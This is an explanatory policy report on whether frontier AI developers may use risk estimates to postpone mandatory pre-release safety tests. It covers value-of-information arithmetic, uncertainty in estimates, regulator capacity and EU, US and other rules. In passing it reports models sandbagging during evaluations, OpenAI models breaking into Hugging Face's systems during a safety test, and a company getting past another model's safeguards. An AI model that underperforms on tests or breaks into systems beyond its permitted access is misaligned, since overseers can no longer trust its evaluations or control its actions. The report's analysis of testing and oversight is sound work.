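# Can Risk Estimates Justify Postponing Required Safety Tests of Frontier AI?

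## Required tests, risk estimates and what it means to postpone a test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of these skills could also help someone who wants to cause mass harm. Some laws, bills and company policies therefore require developers to test such models for dangerous capabilities before release, that is, before anyone outside the company can use them. Testing takes time, and developers compete to release early. A developer that believes its model is safe may ask to release it first and test it later, and may support the request with a risk estimate, which gives the probability of some harm and usually its severity.

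Suppose a company has finished training a model, and a binding rule requires a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The test takes six weeks. The company's analysts estimate a 1 in 100,000 probability that the model contributes to a biological attack in its first year. Its managers want to postpone, or defer, the test, which means releasing the model now and running the test afterwards. If the rule allows exceptions, the company could ask the regulator for a waiver, which is official permission not to meet the requirement, either temporarily or permanently.

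Six weeks is close to the review period legislators are considering. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give government reviewers 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release the model if the reviewers took longer. The hypothetical six-week test would need the extension.

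### What the test measures

A test of this kind usually combines capability tests, safeguard tests and expert red-teaming. In a capability test, evaluators examine what the model can do without restrictions, for example whether it can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. In a safeguard test, they examine the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. In expert red-teaming, which can serve either purpose, specialists (here, biologists and people skilled at getting round safeguards) try to get harmful help from the model.

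A good result on one part is weak evidence about another. A model may look safe only because it knows little biology, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* points out, and then the result doesn't show whether its safeguards work. It is more worrying when a very capable model looks safe because of its refusals, since someone may find a way past them or steal a copy of the model without them. Yet developers and outside evaluators often test a model either with its safeguards or without them, and rarely do both, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

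Most of the six weeks is spent making the test realistic. A multiple-choice quiz on virology takes an afternoon, but testing whether the model helps real people do real tasks requires many qualified participants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the slowness and cost of such studies among the field's unsolved problems.

Developers usually compare the test result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The comparison shows what the model can do, but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

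### What a risk estimate adds

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat a model's capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people would misuse it, how competent and determined they are, and how well prepared society is. A risk estimate tries to account for these factors too.

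The usual way to build one is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break an accident or a misuse into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and engineers at nuclear plants use it to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor core. For biological misuse, Koessler and colleagues mention a division into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A shorter chain is enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers are made up, and each one assumes that the steps before it have already happened:

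- someone with serious intent turns to the model during the year: 0.1
- that person gets useful help past the safeguards: 0.1
- with this help, the person produces a working agent: 0.01
- the person manages to release it effectively: 0.1

The product of these numbers is 0.00001, the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000. If such an attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year.

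Other industries also set risk thresholds, the highest probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the thresholds for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million per year. The company's figure is ten times the most lenient of these, so it is not very low by their standards.

The risk estimate also depends on choices its readers may never see. It may count all biological attacks that involve the model, or only those that would not have happened without it. It may cover only one year, but Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon can take several, in which case the estimate would miss the harm.

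Risk estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Even someone who knew everything about the model could not say whether an attack would occur in a given year, just as someone who has examined a die cannot predict the next throw. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether the die is loaded, and more evidence can reduce it. The finished model either can or cannot talk a novice through a hard laboratory step, but the company does not yet know which, and the six-week test is designed to show which. An estimate made before the test is therefore weakest at the step that the test would inform.

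A single number, or point estimate, hides this, while an interval shows some of it. Suppose the analysts could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction at each of the four steps. If all four estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 81, so the interval would run from about 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 1,200. Independent errors would partly cancel, so the interval would be closer to a factor of nine in each direction. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because if the model is better at biology than the analysts think, the second and third probabilities are both higher than estimated.

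Wide uncertainty can also raise the risk itself. Suppose the analysts think the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 100,000, but the average, which is used to calculate expected harm, is about 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. Two companies could therefore both report "1 in 100,000" in good faith and mean very different things.

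*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) accepts that assessors cannot give precise probabilities for new and rare harms. It asks them instead for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, with their assumptions written down. It also explains why the method is harder to apply to AI than to a power grid. An engineer can divide a grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, and combine those rates. Nobody can yet do the same with a neural network, and its behaviour may change with new training or a new setting. The framework uses test results to calibrate the estimate, so a company that skips the test also loses some of the evidence needed for a good estimate.

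### Five uses of an estimate

People who argue about whether a risk estimate should "count" often have different uses of it in mind. In the six-week case, the estimate could be used in five ways.

| Use of the estimate | What it settles | Is the test finished before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting models | Whether the rule covers this kind of model at all | Yes, for every model covered |
| Setting the scope | Which biological tasks to test, with how many experts | Yes |
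| Interpreting the result | What a given score means for safeguards and release | Yes |
| Postponing the test | Whether the model may go out before the test is done | No, the test comes later |
| Replacing the test | Whether the test takes place at all | No, there is no test |

The uses in the top three rows are largely uncontroversial in principle, and the dispute is about using risk estimates to postpone or replace tests. Experts are scarce, so someone has to decide which models warrant six weeks of their time, and it is sensible to choose tests based on how harm might occur. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a high estimate could oblige a developer to run an extra set of in-depth evaluations. Interpreting results also requires an estimate, because a test score alone doesn't give a probability, although Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to convert scores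 into probabilities.

These distinctions are not always sharp, however. A rule that exempts small models by a limit fixed in advance selects which models to test. But if a company finishes a large model and then declares it harmless enough to skip the test, it is replacing the test with its own risk estimate, even if it calls the decision "scoping". Narrowing a test's scope can also amount to replacing it, for example when a six-week study is cut to an afternoon's quiz. Postponement becomes replacement whenever the late result can no longer change anything. After a bad result, a company can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people will have copies that it can't recall.

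### Where people disagree

One camp holds that a risk estimate may inform a required test but never justify postponing it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, calls for an independent evaluation before every frontier launch and a ban on releasing any model that fails, following the approach used for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Anthropic, itself a developer, asks governments in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and to engage external evaluators.

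One reason for this view is that Koessler and colleagues judge the results of model evaluations to be significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. They conclude that estimates should for now inform high-stakes decisions but not determine them. They were writing about release decisions in general, but the same reasoning applies to releasing a model before a test. They add that a threshold tied to an estimate gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the room for judgement in the method makes that easy. In the invented case, changing just one of the four probabilities from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the model look ten times safer. The drawback of an inflexible rule is that it would delay a nearly harmless model for as long as a dangerous one. Sexton himself concedes that government agencies can take years over a decision, while frontier models ship within months.

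Others would allow postponement under strict conditions. Besides the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000, they would require that the upper end of the interval be low and that someone other than the developer produce or check the figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps of the chain to different assessors, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate. The early release would go to a limited group through a service that the company can switch off, with a fixed date for the test. In the meantime, the company could apply the safeguards that a bad result would have required, a practice known as precautionary classification. These conditions address much of the worry about irreversible harm, but someone must be able to enforce them even if the test is unfinished on the fixed date and the product already has paying customers.

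A related dispute over missed deadlines illustrates that difficulty. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with developers free to release without penalty if the centre does not finish in time. The release would then be allowed because the evaluator was overloaded, rather than because the estimated risk was low. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the evaluator has the least capacity, and suggests a time-limited extension as one alternative.

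Economists and decision theorists tend to start with the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone gathers evidence first. A test has no such value if no result could change the release or the safeguards, however serious the risk it examines. A test that might stop a catastrophe could be worth far more than six weeks of lost sales. This approach therefore does not inherently favour postponing, and could justify more testing than the law requires. It can also account for the quality of a test, which may be rushed if the product is finished and waiting to launch. Its weaknesses are that it relies on the same doubtful probabilities, and that the company would lose sales immediately from a delay while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

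People who hold the remaining position put limited trust in either side's evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current evaluation methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave, and in experiments models have performed below their ability while being evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than its later users will have. A reassuring result after six weeks may therefore show only that the evaluators did not try hard enough.

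The timing of the test may also be wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release suits goods such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. It considers this framework inadequate for AI because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Testing can also cause harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

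This scepticism does not justify postponing the test. If the test is weak, the company loses less by running it late, but its estimate of 1 in 100,000 is also less well supported, because it relies on earlier tests of the same kind. A sceptic would more likely ask for protections that depend on neither the test nor the estimate: secure storage of the model, close monitoring of its use, and a release small enough to reverse.

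## Decision theory and when an estimate could take the place of a test

A test has some value if its result could change the release or the safeguards, and the company can compare that value with what it would lose by waiting. Decision theory gives the company a way to calculate when a low risk estimate justifies releasing the model before testing it.

### Free evidence

An estimate can be correct and still poorly informed. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts how the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this problem in 1957 with a bet on a racehorse. One bettor knows only that the champion jockey will ride the horse, while another knows that and much more. They arrive at different probabilities, though each may have reasoned perfectly from what they knew. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the better-informed estimate. A company with an untested model and a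 risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 is like the bettor who knows only about the jockey. Its estimate may fit the evidence so far, but that doesn't settle whether the company should collect more before acting.

In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good considered someone who has to choose among several acts and can first make an observation without giving up anything of value. Without the observation, this person must pick the one act with the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). With the observation, the person can update the probabilities after seeing the result and pick the best act for that result. Picking the same act whatever the result remains an option, so observing first cannot lower expected utility. It raises expected utility if some possible result would make a different act better.

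The proof rests on one inequality. Let f(a, r) be the utility of act a if the observation gives result r, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

Σᵣ maxₐ f(a, r) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ f(a, r)

On the left, the chooser picks the best act for each result and then adds up, while on the right, the chooser adds up first and must pick one act for all results. Torsell finds versions of the argument earlier than Good's in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

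The result holds only under assumptions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not change the thing observed. His example is a film scene in which Costello is sure a match is dry because he has already lit it. Safety tests can also break this condition, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The chooser must also expect to update correctly and then act on the test result. A company that refuses to move its launch date will not act on it, but a law that blocks release after a bad result would make it do so. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), citing the economist Hirshleifer, adds that gathering information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond. For instance, a rival might rush out its own model on hearing that the company is waiting for a test.

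### Weighing the test against the delay

Real tests cost money, and Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formula from health economics for deciding whether a study is worth doing. Analysts calculate how much they expect the study's data to improve the outcome of the decision, then subtract the cost of the study. The study is worth doing if the result is positive.

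For a release decision with a single kind of harm, a simplified version is enough:

harm avoided = probability that the model is dangerous × share of dangerous models the test catches × size of the harm

The company should test first if the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of the delay. The break-even probability is therefore the cost of the delay divided by the product of the catch rate and the harm.

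In an invented example, releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and delaying release to test the model would cost $50 million. The test catches 80% of dangerous models, and the company prevents all the harm from those it catches. Testing a dangerous model therefore saves $8 billion on average. The break-even probability that the model is dangerous is $50 million divided by $8 billion, or 0.625% (1 in 160). Below that, the delay costs more than it is expected to save. The example favours testing because it ignores false alarms, which would sometimes hold up a harmless model.

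If the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right and only expected cost matters, postponing the test is the better choice. The test would avoid only $80,000 of expected harm, and the harm itself would have to reach $6.25 trillion before the test paid for itself. The choice is harder when the estimate could be far off.

Suppose the analysts' median estimate is 0.3%, less than half the break-even level. They think the true probability is as likely to be above that figure as below it. Suppose also that their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so they consider the true probability as likely to be three times the estimate as a third of it. The outcome then depends on how wide the curve is.

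| | Narrow estimate | Wide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.01% to 9% |
| Mean probability | about 0.38% | about 2.2% |
| Harm avoided by testing first | about $30 million | about $177 million |
| Cost of the delay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Does postponing pass? | Yes, by about $20 million | No, by about $127 million |

(The mean in the right-hand column treats any value above 100% as 100%.)

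The two estimates have the same median, but a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the expected total of harms and costs, decides by the mean. The wider estimate has a higher mean because an upward error by a factor of thirty raises the probability by 8.7 percentage points, from 0.3% to 9%, while a downward error of the same factor lowers it by only 0.29 points. About three-fifths of the wider estimate's mean comes from the top twentieth of the distribution, the part the analysts think least likely. Postponing the test no longer passes the risk-neutral comparison once the interval reaches a factor of about 7.3 in each direction, or roughly 0.04% to 2.2%.

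The width of the interval matters here because the distribution is skewed. With a symmetrical interval of 0.1% to 0.5%, the mean would stay at 0.3%, and a risk-neutral decision-maker would treat the estimate as if it were exact. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always count against postponing. But rare harms tend to produce skewed estimates, because a probability close to zero can fall only slightly but rise a lot.

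The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because a median and an interval are compatible with more than one shape. In the wide case, the lowest mean compatible with the three reported numbers is about 0.59%. The test would then avoid $47 million of harm, and postponing it would be narrowly justified. The highest compatible mean is about 9.2%, and the test would then avoid $735 million of harm. In the narrow case, the top twentieth of the distribution averages about 1.2% under the lognormal curve. If that average were 6.2%, perhaps because the analysts had overlooked a route to harm, the mean would reach the break-even level and the case for postponing would disappear. Data can rarely show which average is right, because this part of the curve describes events that nobody has seen.

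The other inputs are also open to dispute. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the break-even probability doubles to 1.25%, and the accuracy of real tests is uncertain. If instead the delay costs $500 million, the break-even probability rises to 6.25%. It also depends on whose losses are counted, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company that expected to pay for only 5% of the damage would have a break-even probability of 12.5%, twenty times the figure for society as a whole. It would skip many tests that the public would want, even if its risk estimates were honest and accurate.

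Some safety regulators require companies to spend more on safety than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. Koessler and colleagues describe a British principle, now common in several industries, under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator can typically decline a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the narrow case, the company would spend $50 million to avoid $30 million of harm. Few people would call that cost grossly disproportionate, so an estimate that justified postponing the test under the simple comparison would probably not justify it under this principle. Critics say the principle is vague and leads to harmful risk aversion.

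### What a late test could still prevent

The company would still run the postponed test six weeks after release, and a bad result might prevent some of the harm. The arithmetic so far has left this out. Testing before release deserves credit only for preventing the harm that the later test would come too late to stop.

The amount of harm a late alarm can still prevent can reverse the answer. Suppose the model runs on the company's own servers, and a late alarm would prevent 90% of the harm an early one would. In the wide case, testing first then saves only about $18 million more than testing late, so postponing passes despite the poor estimate. Postponing passes as long as this share is above about 72%. If the company publishes the weights, a late alarm can do little, and testing first saves the full $177 million. How the company releases the model can therefore matter as much as the quality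 of its estimate.

The recoverable share is also an estimate, however, and it is easy to be too optimistic about it. Withdrawing access does not remove instructions users have already saved, and a thief may have copied the weights. Someone planning an attack would have good reason to use the model in the first weeks, especially if the company had announced the test date.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a related conclusion about irreversibly developing a natural area whose future value is uncertain. If people will learn more about that value over time, the case for postponing development is stronger, because building now gives up the chance to act on what they learn. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires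 uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Publishing the weights of an untested model meets all three conditions, provided that someone uses the six weeks to test it.

The argument depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. He calls this independent learning. AI models are different because releasing them also produces information. Thousands of users will try things that a small team of evaluators would never think of, and a company that waits learns none of this. This is a reason to release early, but mainly if the company can reverse the release. If it has already published the weights, users may reveal a danger that the company can no longer remove.

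Delaying release can have permanent effects too. A customer may sign a long contract with a rival, or a hospital may suffer an attack through a software flaw that the model would have found. Irreversibility therefore doesn't always favour waiting. Analysts also shouldn't add a premium for it to the calculation above, because that would count the value of keeping the decision open twice. A comparison between testing before release and testing after it already includes that value, provided it uses a realistic estimate of what a late test could prevent.

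### Choosing without one trusted probability

The calculations above need a probability distribution, but sometimes the evidence supports more than one. For example, one team of analysts might arrive at the narrow estimate and another at the wide one, and nobody can show that either made a mistake. Iskandar represents this situation with a credal set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with the evidence.

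One way to use the set is to repeat the calculation for each member. The net benefit of testing first then ranges from a loss of $20 million to a gain of $127 million. Because this range includes zero, whether testing first is worthwhile depends on which team the company believes. Knowing this is useful, but it isn't enough for the company to decide what to do.

Choosing an act requires a further rule. Iskandar uses a maxmin rule, taken from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, which ranks each option by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. For both options that is the wide estimate. Releasing now has an expected cost of about $221 million. Testing first costs $50 million for the delay plus about $44 million for dangerous models that the test misses, or $94 million in all, so the rule favours testing. An estimate could justify postponing under this rule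 if even its most pessimistic credible version fell below break-even. For example, if the most pessimistic credible mean were 0.5%, releasing now would cost $50 million and testing first $60 million.

Iskandar thinks the rule suits a regulator who wants a conclusion that holds for every distribution the evidence allows, but warns that it can be too conservative when the set is broad or includes extreme members. If one adviser insists on a mean of 10% and nobody can rule it out, that adviser effectively makes the decision, however many others disagree. An alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice under a given distribution. Releasing now could fall short by up to $127 million and testing first by up to $20 million, so the regret rule also favours the test in this example.

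Choosing by the worst case can also make new information harmful. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an agent who knows the probability of an event but not how a certain observation relates to it. After the observation, whatever it shows, every probability from 0 to 1 becomes possible, so an agent who guards against the worst case will do no better than toss a coin. If the event was originally very likely or very unlikely, the agent would have done much better by ignoring the observation. Good's result does not cover this case, because it assumes a single probability distribution. A regulator could face the same problem with a new test whose scores have no established connection to real danger.

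Iskandar's definition of the value of information under such rules avoids this problem. Before seeing any data, the chooser compares complete plans that specify an act for every possible result. One of those plans is to ignore the result, so having the data cannot make the best available plan worse. For a required test, this favours writing down in advance what action will follow each score.

Precautionary arguments similarly place the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, and when applied to release alone they always imply testing first. The objection is that delay can also cause serious harm. Suppose the credal set also contains a scenario in which the model is harmless and its early release has a 2% chance of preventing a $10 billion cyberattack. The worst case for testing first is then an expected cost of $250 million, more than the $221 million for releasing now, so the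 maxmin rule favors immediate release. A precautionary argument therefore leads to a clear recommendation only after someone has decided which bad outcomes to take seriously.

### The circularity argument

A more specific objection to postponing is that the company would be relying on a risk estimate that the test should have helped produce. In the scheme that Koessler and colleagues propose, evaluations of a model feed into the estimate of its risk.

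A company can say something about a model before the full test, so the objection goes too far if taken literally. The company knows how much computation went into training, which Koessler and colleagues consider a very imperfect proxy for risk but an easy one to measure early. It may also have results from short automated tests, from unfinished versions of the model and from earlier models. This evidence supports an estimate of some kind, and people often make reasonable decisions on indirect evidence.

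The argument is more convincing as a claim about uncertainty, because skipping the test leaves the estimate with a wide interval, and in the worked example a wide, skewed estimate fails. The company can still use an estimate, but should expect it to support postponing the test only if the indirect evidence is good enough to keep the interval narrow.

The company also cannot lower its estimate in advance because it expects the test to be reassuring. Skyrms shows that for someone who regards an upcoming observation as a genuine way of learning, the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one. In the narrow case, a clean result would lower the probability from about 0.38% to about 0.08%. In about 3 cases in 1,000, the test would raise an alarm and the probability would rise to 100%, since the example has no false alarms. The weighted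 average of these outcomes is still 0.38%. A company that says it is confident of a clean result is therefore restating its original estimate, and it is entitled to the lower figure only once it has that result.

The best reply is that earlier models provide good evidence about new ones. If a model's predecessors were harmless and the new model is a modest update, it seems excessive to assess it as if we knew nothing about it. The strength of this reply depends largely on what the evidence from the predecessors consists of.

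The absence of past disasters is very weak evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose a company has released 20 comparable models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each had the same unknown probability of causing one, a standard 95% upper limit on that probability would be about 14%. To bring the limit below the break-even level of 0.625%, the company would need about 478 harmless releases. No developer has such a record, and the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the new model is no more dangerous than the old ones.

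Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the underlying mistake the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. They compare AI with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but does know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list all the events that need probabilities. This weakens estimates based on the past. It also limits the tests, since Carpenter and colleagues note that evaluators can only look for hazards they have imagined.

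Measured abilities are better evidence. If the previous model failed nearly every laboratory task, and the new one differs only in its writing style, a company has good grounds for a low estimate. These grounds are weaker if the old scores are closer to the capability threshold or the training has changed. They can also fail suddenly if abilities jump from one model to the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, described the 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Estimates based on earlier models' results would have been most wrong about these models, which most needed testing.

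The reply therefore works for minor updates but poorly for new frontier models. A short test of the new model can help to tell the two cases apart. If the model cannot answer elementary virology questions even when evaluators try hard to elicit answers, it is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult procedure, and the company has direct evidence for a lower risk estimate. A good score does not imply that the model could guide a novice, because knowing the answers is not the same as being able to help someone at a laboratory bench.

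### A fixed rule or case-by-case exceptions

Even if postponing a test is sometimes right in theory, a regulator has to decide whether to allow it. US nuclear regulators faced this choice in 2001, when the operator of the Davis-Besse power plant asked to postpone an inspection. A fixed rule requires the test for every covered model, so it will sometimes delay a harmless one. Case-by-case exceptions can avoid those delays, but only if the regulator can tell a good estimate from a bad one.

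The developer chooses many of the inputs and benefits from a low estimate. In the worked example, it can make postponement pass without lowering the median of 0.3%, by reporting an interval that spans a factor of seven in each direction instead of thirty. An outsider may notice an implausible median, but will find it harder to prove that the analysts should have been less confident. Independent assessors could help, and so could dividing the work, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, so that one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and another assigns probabilities and losses to them.

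Honest errors also lead to unwarranted exceptions, because exceptions go to the models with the lowest estimates, and some estimates are low by mistake. Suppose 100 models each have a true probability of 1%, which is above break-even, so all of them should undergo the test first. Nine times out of ten, the analysts' median estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. If errors are lognormal and the analysts correctly report means, about 15 of the 100 models will still have estimates below 0.625% and qualify for an exception.

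A wrong exception also costs more than an unnecessary test. In the narrow case, a fixed rule wastes $20 million, while in the wide case, an exception loses $127 million. Suppose the regulator receives both kinds of application, all of them look narrow on paper, and it grants them all. If more than about 14% are really wide, the fixed rule is cheaper. A regulator that could check the estimates well would reach a different answer, so the case for the rule depends on the regulator's ability to check them as well as on the size of the risks.

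Governments can misuse discretion as well. Sexton reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It acted after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, although Sexton considers it similarly capable. He concludes that such decisions look political even if they are not. Under a fixed rule, developers would at least know in advance what they must do, although someone would still have to judge whether a model had passed.

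The cost of delay, however, grows quickly when evaluators are scarce. If a model must wait six weeks for a team before its six-week test begins, the total delay in the worked example costs $100 million and the break-even probability doubles to 1.25%. If two models are waiting for the same team, the team should normally start with the one whose test would avoid more harm. Using estimates to order the queue seems sensible even under a fixed rule. The pressure will come from the developer of the model at the back, who will ask why a low-risk product should wait for months.

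The US government's testing capacity is small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has been renamed, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. IFP puts the budget at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

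The centre may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from its parent agency, shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. That is close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for basic evaluations. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million to carry out all the tasks the government has given it, and Sexton calls for at least $100 million. Even if Congress agrees to the request, hiring will take time. FedScoop reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supports more resources for the centre but told Congress that testing experts are hard to recruit because private companies pay them much more.

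These figures weaken the argument that scarce staff justify postponement. In the worked example, delaying a single model costs five times the centre's annual allocation. If doubling that allocation halved even one such delay, it would save $25 million for an extra $10 million. Society would do better to pay for more evaluators than to accept less evidence. But a regulator cannot spend money it does not have, and a law that requires more tests than anyone can carry out will produce either long queues or superficial tests.

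Early access to a model that can find software flaws can also help the owners of a power grid or a bank repair those flaws before attackers find them. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure in the United States, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. If access six weeks earlier would prevent $100 million of damage, the full cost of delay in the worked example rises to $150 million and the break-even probability to almost 1.9%.

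Defenders do not need a public release, however. Sexton proposes a tiered release in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model first. An executive order of June 2026 takes a step in this direction. According to MeriTalk, it tells agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. With a tiered release, defenders can start work while evaluators complete the test, so most of the extra $100 million no longer counts as a cost of delaying the public release. A rule that banned all access outside the developer before the test would lose this benefit unless it had a written exception for defenders. The exception would need to specify who counts as a defender and how they must secure the model, since an untested model stolen from a power company could do as much harm as one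 stolen from its developer.

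## What laws, codes and bills say about postponing tests

No enacted law discussed below states that a risk estimate may inform a required test but not postpone it, so the answer has to be inferred from what each law requires before release and which exceptions it allows. Some laws require developers to publish their test results but not to run tests, so there is no required test to postpone. The European Union's rules come closest to letting estimates inform a test without delaying it. A memorandum for US government agencies is furthest from this, since it lets an official waive a test based on a written risk assessment.

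| Rule | Who must act | What must happen before release or use | Can a low risk estimate postpone a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation and a full risk assessment | No, but evidence of low risk can remove the need for outside evaluators |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses | A conformity assessment | No, but an urgent public need can |
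| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use AI | Testing of high-impact uses | A risk assessment can support a waiver, but low risk alone is not a ground |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | A security assessment and a filing | No such exception |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A published report | It depends on the developer's own policy |
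| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No audit tied to a release | The annual audit does not hold up a release |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. Under Article 52, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must substantiate the argument, and the European Commission can reject it. A risk estimate can therefore help exempt a model from these duties. But the Commission makes that decision, which determines whether the duties apply, not when the developer must carry them out.

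Article 55 requires the developers of these models to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The article sets no deadline for this, but under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A developer that released first and tested later could argue that it had missed no express deadline, but this would be a weak defence because Article 55 also requires it to assess and mitigate the model's risks, which is hard to do without evaluating the model.

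The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more precise. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer completes a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The developer identifies the risks, evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer may not go ahead.

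In this sequence, the risk estimate draws on the evaluations, so it cannot easily justify postponing them. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its evaluators failed to elicit all of the model's capabilities. A wide interval around the estimate therefore makes release harder to justify but does not change when the test is due.

Under the code, a developer does not need independent outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any change in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.

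This resembles the argument that a modest update to a harmless model should get a lower risk estimate. Under the code, a developer can use this argument only with fresh measurements of the new model, and must still complete its own assessment before release. In the six-week case, the company could save the time needed to bring in outside biologists, but it could not release the model based on the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

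A developer may also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. It must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than letting a deadline lapse, because the missing evidence weakens the developer's case for release.

The clearest permission to delay applies to a safety report. A developer normally gives this report to the EU's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it delivers an interim report on time that explains why it is going ahead with the release. It can use the extra days to finish writing the report, but not to finish the risk assessment.

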